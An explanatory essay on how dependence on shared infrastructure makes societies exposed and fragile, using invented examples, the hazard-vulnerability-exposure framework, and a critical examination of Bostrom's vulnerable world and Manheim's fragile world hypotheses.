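# Exposed and fragile worlds: how dependence on shared infrastructure makes modest shocks costly, and what AI adds

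## What makes a society exposed rather than merely vulnerable?

Most people today get their water, food, money and heat through large technical systems that they rarely see and could not repair, such as electricity grids, payment networks, freight schedules and software in distant data centres. AI has recently become another system that others depend on. Storms, software faults and late shipments are routine, but when many essential services depend on the same few systems, a routine event can do as much damage as a disaster. Disaster researchers, engineers and scholars of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) have each worked on part of this problem. These fields use the same terms in different ways. "Exposure" causes most of the confusion, and a small example helps to clarify it.

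### One power cut, two towns

Aldmoor and Brinley are two invented towns of 20,000 people each, at the end of the same transmission line. A winter storm brings the line down, and both towns lose electricity for three days.

Aldmoor is in poor repair. Its water mains leak and the generator at its clinic is thirty years old. But the water runs downhill from a reservoir that two local engineers treat by hand, the shops take cash, and a wholesaler on the edge of town keeps about two weeks of flour, tins and dried milk. The generator fails on the first night of the power cut. The clinic loses its vaccines and has to move three patients, and some old people get dangerously cold. Everyone else is uncomfortable but can drink, eat and buy things. The town is more or less back to normal on the evening the power returns.

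Brinley has newer equipment and looks after it. Its pipes are sound, its hospital tests the generator every month, and its water pumps and shop tills have backup power. But the pumps, card payments and supermarket orders all depend on one data centre 300 kilometres away, reached over the mobile phone network. Six hours into the power cut, the batteries in the phone masts run flat. The pumps shut down, as designed, because they have lost contact with their control software. The tills still have power but cannot take cards, and few people have cash. The supermarkets hold a day and a half of fresh food, and no lorries come because no orders have gone out. On the second morning the water tower runs dry, leaving the hospital with electricity but no water. When mains power returns, a technician has to drive out and restart each pump, and the shelves take another week to fill.

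Both towns faced the same hazard, meaning the event or process that does the harm. For the towns, the hazard was the power cut. For the grid operator, the storm was the hazard and the power cut was the harm, so the label depends on whose risk is in question. Both towns also had vulnerabilities, internal weaknesses that made something likely to break when the hazard arrived. Aldmoor had its old generator and leaking mains. Brinley's pumps stopped when they lost a signal, and nobody in town knew how to restart them. An inspector with a checklist of such weaknesses might well have given Brinley the better mark.

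The towns differed in their exposure, meaning how far and by what routes a hazard can reach the weak points. In Aldmoor the power cut affected only what ran on mains electricity. In Brinley it also spread through the phone masts to the pumps, the tills and the supermarket orders, disrupting all three at once because they all relied on the masts. Suppose that two months later, on a calm day, the data centre has a software fault. Brinley again loses its water control, payments and food orders, while nobody in Aldmoor notices anything. Brinley's connections made a local hazard worse and also exposed the town to hazards 300 kilometres away that would not otherwise have affected it.

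Fragility is the tendency to suffer large losses from small or unexpected disturbances. Brinley is fragile because it lost its water supply when the batteries in some phone masts were flat for a few hours. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going through a disturbance and to recover afterwards. Robertson and Bond (2025), in *Technological and Biological Systems’ Resilience*, found more than 218,000 documents when they searched an academic database for the word, and reported wide agreement that nobody has yet produced an adequate overall definition. They start from a typical one, in which a resilient system withstands a major disruption with acceptable degradation and recovers in an acceptable time. They explain that "acceptable time" covers both how long users can go before the failure hurts them and how long the system has before something else in it breaks. Brinley's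 water tower kept the town supplied for about a day, but the repair took more than three.

Robertson and Bond add that recovery depends on someone or something able to carry out repairs, a requirement that definitions of resilience tend to leave out. A failed part stays failed until someone notices, works out what to do, finds the materials and fits them. Their example is the Voyager spacecraft, which carries no workshop, technician or spares, so damage that a technician on Earth could easily repair would be permanent. Brinley's pumps were not quite in that position, but for three days they were closer to it than Aldmoor's hand-run reservoir was.

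### Hazard times vulnerability times exposure

The fullest attempt to bring these distinctions into the study of global risk comes from three scholars writing from the side of law and policy. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complained that research on existential risk had concentrated on hazards, the asteroids and pandemics and engineered weapons that could end humanity in one blow, and had paid too little attention to the condition of the society that the blow lands on. They borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

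Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

In the version reprinted in a 2024 anthology, Liu and colleagues describe the hazard as what kills us, vulnerability as how we die, and exposure as the interface between the two. In their example, an earthquake threatens a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings and institutions would give way under a shock of that size. Sturdy buildings on a fault line and flimsy ones on stable ground are both fairly safe.

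They then sort vulnerabilities by how they come about. Three of their four categories follow distinctions that lawyers already draw between omission, negligence and intention. Each has an example that bears on infrastructure:

- Ontological vulnerability comes with being a human in this universe. Bodies need food, water and air almost without a break. No utility can engineer that need away, and it is the reason a dry tap becomes an emergency within days.
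- Passive vulnerability comes from omission, where nobody has built the defence. The world has no warning system for supervolcanoes, for instance.
- Active vulnerability comes from things people did build, without enough care about how they might fail. Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in the design of Intel processors, sat inside computers everywhere. National electricity grids that are centralised and much alike, and so open to a single solar flare, belong here too.
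- Intentional vulnerability is a weakness that somebody keeps on purpose. An intelligence service may discover a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure and say nothing, in the hope of using it against a rival state.

Sorting vulnerabilities this way matters because they need different remedies. Legislators can do nothing about the body's need for water, a fair amount about defences nobody has funded, and a great deal about a flaw their own agencies are concealing. In Brinley, the missing manual restart is a passive vulnerability and the automatic shutdown is an active one.

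Liu and colleagues divide exposure into a parallel set of categories. People are ontologically exposed to supervolcanoes simply by living on Earth. Their example of exposure that a society knowingly accepts is New Orleans, which lies between a lake, a river and the Gulf of Mexico. After Hurricane Katrina some argued for abandoning the city, but the US government spent billions on rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, aware that it would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues do not condemn this. People stay in San Francisco, Tehran and Kathmandu because of culture, history and livelihood, and societies care about other things besides survival.

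Between those two poles is the exposure that societies create by accident, through arrangements they made for some other purpose. This part of the argument applies most directly to places like Brinley. Liu and colleagues suggest that common global infrastructures such as the internet and energy markets count as exposures rather than vulnerabilities, because they create new ways for hazards to reach weak points. For example, a fault on one continent can stop a pharmacy on another because the internet connects them.

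The distinction between vulnerability and exposure is less consistent than the tables suggest. The same paper lists centralised electricity grids under vulnerability and energy markets under exposure, and it is hard to see what principle separates them. A workable rule is to treat the part that breaks as a vulnerability and the connection that carries the harm as an exposure. If a solar storm burns out a transformer and a town loses its water as a result, the transformer is a vulnerability of the grid, and the town's dependence on it is part of the town's exposure. The same equipment can appear in both descriptions, which is untidy but harmless as long as the analyst keeps track of which one is meant.

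### Can a minor hazard be enough?

The paper's boldest claim is that a catastrophe does not require a catastrophic hazard. Liu and colleagues accept that a few hazards would be enough on their own. If a physics experiment somehow made this region of space unlivable, sturdy institutions would not help. In other cases, a weakness still needs something to trigger it, but if the vulnerability or the exposure is severe enough, the trigger can be small, or even a build-up of minor events that nobody noticed. In the formula, the word "existential" then describes the vulnerability or the exposure instead of the hazard.

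The paper draws its evidence from histories of collapse, mainly the popular syntheses of Jared Diamond, Niall Ferguson and Ronald Wright. Ferguson describes civilisations as complex systems that look stable for a long time and then collapse after a slight disturbance, as a sandcastle does when one more grain is added. Wright describes societies that strain their land and water so much that an ordinary bad year can finish them. The paper adds that societies that once rose and fell separately have now merged, so factors that used to bring down one civilisation might act on all of them together.

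This makes the claim a serious possibility but falls well short of showing how often such things happen. Histories of collapse start with societies that collapsed and work backwards to the trigger. They do not count the bad harvests and minor wars that equally strained societies survived. Without that count, we cannot tell whether a small shock usually topples a susceptible society or hardly ever does. The mechanism is believable at the scale of a town, as Brinley shows. Whether it applies to a whole civilisation depends on how failures spread between systems, which can be studied mathematically.

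### Why the product is not a calculation

Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that their formula is not a mathematically valid equation and only expresses how the variables relate. The reason matters because people put scores into such formulas and then trust the result.

Suppose a planner grades vulnerability and exposure from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two grades to estimate risk. One town scores 1 for vulnerability and 5 for exposure, which gives 5. Another scores 2 and 3, which gives 6, so the second town seems to be at greater risk. But the grades only show order, so the planner could just as well label the top grade 7 instead of 5. The first town would then come out at 7 and the ranking would flip, because the product depends on the choice of labels as well as on the risk.

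The factors are also not independent. When Brinley connected its pumps to the data centre, the same purchase added a new route for hazards (exposure) and a new way for the pumps to fail (vulnerability), and neither can be changed while the other is held fixed. Real failures of this kind also tend to come in steps, rather than the smooth changes that multiplication gives. Brinley was fine for the first six hours and still had water until the tower ran dry, when it lost its supply entirely.

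Two points still hold. First, if any factor is zero, the risk is zero, so a hazard that cannot reach anything breakable is harmless. Second, there are three places to intervene instead of one. A town that cannot prevent storms can still repair its weak points or reduce the number of things a storm can reach.

### What disaster agencies mean by exposure

In flood mapping and earthquake insurance, exposure has a narrower meaning. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the official terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as the situation of people, infrastructure, housing, production capacities and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. The measure is the number of people or types of assets in the area. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, from the UN's online library on disaster risk, defines risk as the same product of three terms that Liu and colleagues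 use, and likewise concludes that a hazard poses no risk in an area with no exposure.

On this reading Aldmoor and Brinley are equally exposed, because they have the same number of people under the same storm. The agencies can still record that Brinley fares worse, but they have to count it as vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a community or system more susceptible to a hazard, which would include Brinley's reliance on one data centre.

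The product can give the wrong answer when the hazard is somewhere else. If a river floods the data centre, 300 kilometres from Brinley, none of Brinley's people or buildings are in the flood zone. Its exposure is therefore nil, and the product puts its risk at nil too, yet its taps run dry. An analyst could correct the result by counting the data centre among Brinley's assets, but that requires knowing that Brinley depends on it, which is the point in question. Software faults are even harder to fit into this method. The agencies' definition of a hazard includes human activity that causes disruption, so a faulty update should qualify, but nobody can map its hazard-prone area.

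The agencies' use of "exposure" to mean location suits their purpose. PreventionWeb (2015), in notes to a UN assessment of disaster risk, explains that risk there normally means the probability of deaths, injuries or damaged capital over a given period, and for floods, storms and earthquakes one can estimate that from locations and building types. Treating exposure as a set of routes covers more of what can go wrong in a connected society, but it makes exposure much harder to measure.

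### Counting from the tap

In *A theory of exposure*, Robertson, Munoz and Michael (2018) try to measure exposure from the point of view of an end user who needs a particular thing. They work out how much the technology that delivers it adds to that user's vulnerability. Most studies of infrastructure instead take the point of view of the owner, who wants to keep a grid or a network running.

The method begins with a service and an acceptable level of it, such as enough drinkable water for one household. The analyst lists everything that the last step in the supply requires, then everything those things require, and so on upstream. The result is a logical statement built from "and" and "or". The analyst then counts the single failures, pairs of failures and sets of three that would cut the user off. The single failures matter most. Each occurs at a single point of failure, a component whose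 loss stops everything that relies on it.

A hypothetical family on the fifth floor of an apartment block depends on five things for its water: the treatment works, the chlorine used there, the water main, the pump in the basement, and the grid electricity that drives both the works and the pump. Any one of these can fail and leave the family without water, so the count of single failures is five.

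The residents now pool their money to buy a diesel generator for the basement pump. The count stays at five because the treatment works still runs on the grid, so when the grid fails the pump has power but no water to lift. If the water company also installs a generator at the works, the grid stops being a single point of failure and the count drops to four. A grid failure would now stop the water only if one of the two generators also failed, which makes two dangerous pairs. Finally, the residents put a rainwater tank with a hand-operated filter in the yard, so that no single failure can cut off the family's water.

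| Arrangement | Single failures that cut off water | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator for the basement pump | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generator at the treatment works as well | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rainwater tank and hand filter as well | 0 | 4 | 2 |

(The table counts a pair or set of three failures only if no fewer of them would be enough to cut off the water.) The tank without either generator would also have left no single failure that could cut off the water, and five pairs that could. The tank is the cheapest item on the list, and it helps the most because it shares nothing with the rest of the supply. The basement generator was money badly spent, at least for water, and the residents could not have learned this by inspecting their own building.

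According to Robertson and Bond, a resilient response is impossible in two cases. The first is when a system relies completely on one subsystem and that subsystem fails. The second is when a system has several subsystems that all need the same input and that input stops. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness or a supplier. It is easy to miss because the system appears to have spares. Robertson and Bond also see limited value in stockpiles and backups, which they regard as ways to gain time. At ten litres a person a day, a 1,000-litre tank lasts a family of four 25 days without rain, which is long enough if someone repairs the water main within two weeks but only delays the shortage if nobody does.

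The count is useful partly because it needs no probabilities. In ordinary risk analysis, experts list the hazards and estimate how likely each one is, but they leave some out. Their estimates are also of little use against a saboteur, who will look for the weak point and attack it. Counting weak points requires knowing only how people have put the system together. However, the count treats a sturdy steel pipe and an unreliable pump as equals. It also depends on how finely the analyst divides the system, since a treatment works can be one component or five hundred. It is therefore better for comparing two designs for the same household, drawn at the same level of detail, than for comparing countries. The count also ignores repair time, so a failure that takes an hour to fix counts the same as one that takes a month.

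Robertson (2020), in *The technological ‘exposure’ of populations; characterisation and future reduction*, nevertheless applies the idea to whole populations rather than single users, and finds that their exposure is high and increasing. Robertson also extends it to "existential threats" to humanity. An increase is plausible, since every service that gets an internet connection can then also fail in the ways that connection can. The rate of increase is less clear, and any single figure for a population deserves some caution because of what the count leaves out.

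### Four tests for an exposed society

These strands support a working definition of an exposed society as one whose essential services rely on shared systems that it cannot see clearly, control, or do without for long. Each of the four parts of this definition can be tested empirically.

- Shared reliance: how many essential services stop if this one system stops? For Brinley's data centre the answer is three.
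- Opacity: before anything went wrong, could the people responsible have drawn a map of what their services depend on? Brinley's council knew about its own pumps. It had no particular reason to know that the supermarkets' ordering software ran in the same building.
- Lack of control: can the people who suffer from the failure repair it, or make somebody else repair it? Brinley had to wait for a technician to arrive, and during the software fault it could only wait.
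- Short tolerance of interruption: does serious harm begin before the repair is likely to be finished? Robertson and colleagues observe that a few days without water, electricity or fuel can turn into a humanitarian or security crisis, especially in densely populated places.

These conditions cause trouble only in combination. Everyone in Aldmoor shares one reservoir, but they can see it, they run it, and the engineers live in town. A global video service is shared, opaque and far beyond its viewers' control, but they could do without it for a year. All four tests are matters of degree, and no threshold separates exposed societies from the rest, so applying the label takes judgement. The last test is probably the one to look at first, because it compares how long users can hold out with how long the repair will take, and people can estimate both. A fallback, meaning an older, simpler or manual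 way of doing the job, lengthens the time users can hold out.

On most days of most years, Brinley has the better arrangement, with cleaner water, cheaper and fresher food, and a safer hospital. Connections bring help as well as harm. If something poisons Aldmoor's reservoir, the town has no other supply, and if the harvest around it fails, its two weeks of flour will not last long. Isolated communities have starved because they lacked the kind of trade routes that now leave others exposed. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to exposure. The four tests identify connections that have no alternative and whose terms the people who depend on them neither understand nor set.

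The distinction also matters in practice, because a town can usually find and fix its vulnerabilities with its own budget, while its exposure lies largely in other people's equipment and decisions. Brinley could have replaced every pipe and generator it owned, and the outcome of the storm would have been much the same.

"Exposed society" is a convenient label for this condition, not an established term, and "exposed world" doesn't seem to be one either. Liu and colleagues write about existential exposure, and Robertson writes about technological exposure. The closest established terms name two hypotheses about where technology is heading. Under Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless governance changes greatly. Under David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, continued development makes societies ever more fragile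 until some shock causes complete collapse.

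## What does the fragile world hypothesis claim, and does its argument hold?

The fragile world hypothesis came after the simpler vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn one yet, and a ball can't be put back once drawn. His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists had done the work.

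Bostrom claims that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world's condition today. States cannot reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

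A black ball could make mass destruction easy for individuals, as in the glass-and-battery story, or give powerful states a reason to strike first. It could also tempt millions of people to do something that is only slightly harmful each time but ruinous in total, a case Bostrom calls "worse global warming". Or it could carry a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet. In each case, the cause is a particular technology or level of technology.

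### Harmless inventions that add up

The short preprint *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) proposed a further possibility, that white and grey balls could accumulate until civilisation collapses by default, with no black ball among them.

To explain how, *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) replaces the urn with a landscape. A robot, which stands for civilisation, explores dangerous ground scattered with rewards, which stand for new technologies. At each step it can search for something new or keep using what it has already found. If it is too timid, it will miss most of the rewards, but being too bold may lead it into a trap, which corresponds to one of Bostrom's black balls. The robot may also dig too deep or disturb a slope, so that a later step onto ordinary-looking ground sets off an avalanche. The landscape suits this idea better than the urn because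 the balls in an urn don't affect one another, whereas the safety of the robot's next step depends on all its earlier digging.

His example is farming. At its most efficient, the traditional family farm needed a family to run it, a blacksmith for ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull things. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work. But the list was short, most items had substitutes, and a farmer whose ox died could usually borrow a neighbour's, since oxen on different farms rarely died at the same time. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised chips and the factories that make them, an internet connection, and remote servers that run machine learning on crop data. If the servers stop, a maize farmer may not know where to water, or may be unable to run the irrigation at all. A dairy farmer whose stock records are kept only in an online service may not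 know what feed to order and could be unable to feed the cows.

The change in how failures coincide matters more than the longer list of things that can fail. Suppose 100 farms each lose their harvest one year in twenty. If the losses are independent, about five farms fail in a typical year, and the other 95 can help them. If all 100 farms depend on one server that fails one year in twenty, the average is still five lost harvests a year, but all 100 farms fail together about once every twenty years, and none can help the others.

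The comparison slightly understates the old farm's risk, because neighbours share weather and a drought could ruin a whole district. The modern farm avoids some local disasters but is exposed to rarer and wider ones, and the example does not give the numbers needed to judge whether that is worse overall. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical, but he worries that dependence is growing while the ability to use backups disappears.

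Manheim then proposes that if technological development never stops, "systemic fragility will increase to the point that the possibility of a shock" big enough to cause complete collapse "approaches certainty". In 2018 he described the mechanism more plainly, writing of "ever-smaller shocks" becoming able to bring everything down. On this account, future storms, faults and strikes could cause collapse even if they are no worse than today's, because the shock needed to cause it keeps getting smaller. Unlike Bostrom, he sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a collapse, and he gives no date, which makes the hypothesis hard to test as it stands.

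### What has to be true

Manheim is unusually open about what would prove him wrong. Manheim lists three assumptions about individual systems, and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- Efficiency keeps winning over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. The trend would reverse if future inventions made all the critical systems sturdier. Distributed computing that carries on when some machines fail is arguably both more efficient and more robust.
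- Society does not end up with far more resources than it can use. Eric Drexler, a technologist, has described a future in which supply outruns demand, and there robustness would be easy to afford. Robin Hanson, an economist, has described one in which simulated human minds compete so hard that no surplus remains.
- Fragility stays hard to identify, so that at least some failures come as a surprise. If engineers could see every weak point in advance, they could protect each with a specific backup instead of paying for general slack.

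Individual systems break constantly without taking civilisation with them, so he adds three preconditions for collapse:

- People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones, because other things have come to depend on them or because no simpler version exists.
- Failures are rare enough that people go on building until the systems are far too complex to maintain or replace, and only then does one fail.
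- Failures spread from system to system like dominoes, or strike many systems together because all of them rely on the same thing.

If each of the six conditions had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that all six held. They aren't independent, since people don't fix fragility they can't see, so the true figure could be much higher. Manheim acknowledges that the argument needs several uncertain claims to be true together, but maintains that each is plausible and supported by some evidence.

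The first assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks, because one critical system is enough. To refute it, a critic has to show that farming, communications, transport and every other critical system will become sturdier. But the argument then depends heavily on the last precondition, that the failure of that one system can bring down the others. Connections between systems do not always spread harm. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes several disciplines that study how complex linkages contribute to resilience as well as to fragility.

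Manheim calls the assumption about hidden fragility particularly critical. His evidence is that designers plan for the faults they expect. Engineers know that hard disks fail, so they store data on several, but keep only as many copies as they need to meet a reliability target. The resulting system copes very well with disk failures but has little spare capacity for other faults. *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020) partly supports him, concluding that the process that creates fragility also hides it. The essay is optimistic that mathematical tools can uncover this fragility, but pessimistic about whether public debate can turn the findings into action. If so, engineers may learn to see the fragility while it remains, in practice, hidden from voters and ministers.

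### No way back

Path dependence means that past choices make it difficult or impossible to return to an earlier arrangement. When a farm computerises, it scraps the old equipment, and the workers who knew the old methods retire. Software is also hard to reverse, even if someone keeps a copy of the old version. An old program may not run on a new operating system, an old operating system has no drivers for new hardware, and the factories that made the old hardware have closed. Manheim expects societies to notice the problem late. A society that notices it is one step past the point of safety could step back with difficulty, but one that notices four or five steps later could not do so in time.

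The 2018 preprint gives a neater example, a computer network that needs protocol A to set up protocol B, and protocol B to run protocol A. Its builders started it on an older version of A that did not need B. If the network ever shuts down completely, people will need that older version to restart it, but they won't be able to send it over the network. They could mail copies, provided that the postal service and the phones needed to arrange it do not use the network. Manheim offers this as a thought experiment, but adds that he cannot rule out that it describes international communications today.

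The best objection is that a society in trouble may be able to get water, food or messages another way, without returning to its old system. The apartment residents, for example, added a simple rainwater tank beside their existing water supply rather than restoring an earlier one. People can build such fallbacks at any time before the failure, however many steps they have taken. Path dependence can also lock in good arrangements, such as a cautious safety standard that has become too expensive to abandon.

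This weakens the claim of irreversibility, but scale is still a problem. One building can keep a tank and a hand filter. A parallel way of feeding several billion people would be much harder to set up, and the farming methods that modern ones replaced fed far fewer people. So the precondition probably holds for a few very large systems and fails for many small ones.

### Forests and factories

A common objection to the hypothesis is that forests and reefs are more complex than any power grid and have lasted much longer, so complexity alone cannot be fatal. Manheim replies with the ecologist C. S. Holling's argument that ecological resilience differs from engineering resilience. In an ecosystem, several species overlap in what they do but differ enough that one disease rarely kills them all. Engineers, by contrast, usually remove duplication to save money, and the backups they keep are often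 identical to the original. A good programmer who finds two pieces of code doing the same job merges them into one. The program then has fewer bugs, but any bug that remains affects everything that uses the code. Running two copies of the same faulty software doesn't help, because both fail on the same input.

He also considers whether markets could do the work of evolution, with competing firms supplying the variety. He doubts it, because global markets are consolidating and because the large banks of 2007 spread risk to one another through their size and complexity. He does not expect people to compensate for fragility indefinitely either. Workers who notice a problem and improvise make a fragile system safer, but competition pushes firms and armies to automate their jobs.

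The contrast with designed systems makes ecosystems look more resilient than they are. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptive cycle, a theory from ecology that Holling helped found. In this theory, a system first expands into new territory, then slowly accumulates resources while growing more connected and more rigid. Eventually the rigid system collapses, and what is left reorganises. The theory covers natural systems too, so if it is right, neither growing fragility nor renewal after collapse is peculiar to designed systems. Survivorship bias also makes ecosystems look more resilient, because the forests we can study today are the ones that did not collapse for good.

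Manheim also raises a counterexample himself. Modern computer networks are not fragile in the way his argument predicts, because their designers set out to make them robust. He concludes that we should not expect resilience where nobody designed for it, which seems correct. But this leaves open whether people will design for it. Programmers already know how to have separate teams write versions of critical software that fail differently, but they seldom do, mostly because it costs more.

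### Who pays for the slack?

That cost leads to Manheim's economic argument, the strongest of the four. The resilience of the whole system is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Manheim adds that firms also neglect resilience because a firm can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure costs other people far more.

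Suppose a company worth £10 million runs the ordering software for several thousand farms. Each year it has a 1% chance of a failure that would bankrupt it and cost its customers another £90 million. A backup system would remove the risk for £300,000 a year. The company's own expected loss is £100,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the backup. But the expected loss to the company and its customers together is £1 million a year, so the backup would save them much more than it costs.

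This is very close to what Bostrom calls "worse global warming", where many small choices add up. Bostrom suggests that a private gain of under 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an action that is ruinous in total. A firm can easily save that much by dropping a backup or sharing a cheaper supplier. But some fragility would remain even if everyone cooperated, because nobody knew about it. That part looks more like Bostrom's hidden danger, and better incentives would do little about it.

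Governments exist partly to supply what markets do not. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees that markets undersupply safety and mentions the standard remedy of taxing technologies that harm third parties. Regulators can also require backups, and the farms can write penalties into their contracts. A deeper difficulty is that the public-good argument explains why resilience is too low at any one time, but not why it should keep falling. For example, a country can spend half of what it should on flood defences every year for a century and still become steadily safer.

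Economic growth might push in that safer direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society in which every advance in technology makes existential catastrophe more likely, unless people give up some consumption for safety. In one version of the model, the yearly risk is proportional to A × x², where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. If society cuts x by about 40% each time A doubles, consumption (A × x) still rises by 19% with each doubling, while the risk falls by 29%. The paper shows that a rational planner would choose a path of this general kind if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people grow richer. Risk then rises early in development and falls later, as some kinds of pollution do.

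Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is the most serious challenge to the hypothesis, but it depends on a planner who sees the risk and can spend the whole society's money on reducing it. Manheim's firms cannot do that, and no government does it for systems that cross dozens of borders. Even a rich and sensible planner cannot protect a weak point that nobody has found. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for cases where policy fails badly enough to overturn their result. How far infrastructure is such a case is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

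### The trouble with rare failures

Manheim argues that making failures rarer can be dangerous. After a small failure, engineers investigate, managers find money, and someone discovers the weak point. When small failures are rare, systems build up what Manheim calls a "complexity overhang". Firms invest moderately in reliability, which prevents the small failures they would have learned from. Their systems keep growing, so they are larger and more entangled when the next failure comes.

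Suppose that unexamined complexity grows by 5% a year, that each failure does damage in proportion to it (one unit at the starting level), and that the clean-up returns complexity to that level. If failures come every five years, complexity grows by 28% before each one. After fifty years without a failure, it grows more than elevenfold. Total damage over the fifty years is about the same, at 12.8 units for the ten small failures and 11.5 for the single large one. In this example, rare failures are worse only if damage beyond some size is impossible to recover from, as the hypothesis supposes.

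This can make the hypothesis seem hard to refute, since frequent failures would count as evidence of fragility and rare ones as evidence that trouble is building up. But it can be tested by looking at the size of failures. If Manheim is right, the worst failures should grow relative to the size of the system as ordinary ones become less common. If the worst failures shrink too, he is wrong about that system. Engineers can also learn without waiting for accidents, by investigating near misses, running drills, and switching off components on purpose to see what happens. A society that did this widely could have rare failures and little overhang.

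The argument also has some tension in it. Complexity can accumulate only if failures are rare, yet Manheim thinks that large systems fail often enough to make a long accumulation somewhat unlikely, as long as the failures are separate. He therefore concludes that collapse is inevitable only if failures become more correlated or larger over time, so the shared server in the farm example matters more to his case than the length of the list.

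### How certain is "certainty"?

Let p(t) be the chance of collapse in year t, given that civilisation has survived until then. The chance of surviving the first T years is the product

S(T) = (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T))

If the annual chance of collapse, p, stays at 0.1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Any constant annual risk above zero makes collapse nearly certain over a long enough period, even if fragility never increases.

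If the risk in year t is instead 1% divided by t², it is 1% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.01% in the tenth. Every year still carries some risk, but this civilisation has about a 98% chance of never collapsing.

The dividing line is whether the yearly risks, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that survival is possible only if they do. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, reach the same line from another direction, and find that if risk falls in proportion to a power of time, the power has to be greater than one. Four invented patterns of risk show how much turns on this:

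| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by t | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1% divided by t² | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.01%, doubling every century | 99% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The last row is the closest to what Manheim has in mind, and its first century is the safest of the four, so a long run of good years is weak evidence against him. The second row shows a different problem with his hypothesis. Collapse is certain there in the strict sense, but the chance of survival takes roughly 10³⁰ years to fall to a half, far longer than the universe has existed. As the hypothesis is worded, "approaches certainty" covers both a collapse our grandchildren could face and one too distant to matter.

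So the hypothesis holds only if resilience fails indefinitely to keep pace with fragility, which is an empirical claim about p(t) that the mathematics can't settle. Nobody has measured p(t) for a technological civilisation, and there is only one to observe. Simulations can't replace that measurement, because their results follow from the modeller's assumptions. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), for example, reports 200 simulated runs of each of a set of imagined futures over 1,000 years. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapsed, while "Big Brother" collapsed nearly ten times per run on average.

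Resilience may only have to grow slowly to keep up with risk. Sandberg and Armstrong consider something that survives as long as at least one copy of it does, and whose owner promptly replaces lost copies. If each copy has a 10% chance a year of being destroyed, a schedule that reaches about five copies after 1,000 years and nine after a million gives it some chance of lasting for ever. The number of copies has to grow only with the logarithm of time. This works if the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that in practice the risks that hit every copy at once will dominate, and past that point more copies don't help. They were writing about individuals and information, but the same limit applies to grids and food supplies whose backups share a supplier.

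### Remedies when nobody is to blame

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police so effectively that nobody can carry out an act of mass destruction, and build strong global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. Stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, so he concentrates on policing and governance. His most extreme illustration is a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear round the neck, with AI monitoring the video and audio for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

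Manheim accepts that restricting technology and governing it globally would plausibly reduce fragility too, but policing and better motives would not. The farmer who moves the irrigation controls to a remote server means no harm and breaks no law, and even constant surveillance would show only a sensible business decision. Manheim doesn't go this far here, but a worldwide surveillance network would be one more system on which everything else relied, and a global authority that imposed the same standard everywhere might make failures more alike.

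Manheim wants research funders to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience, and to consider how other technologies might fail and what would fail with them. He also recommends finding and reducing fragility wherever that is cheap. These recommendations are closer to Bostrom's than Manheim suggests when he contrasts their views, because Bostrom also endorses differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Manheim would count fallbacks and sturdier designs among the protective technologies.

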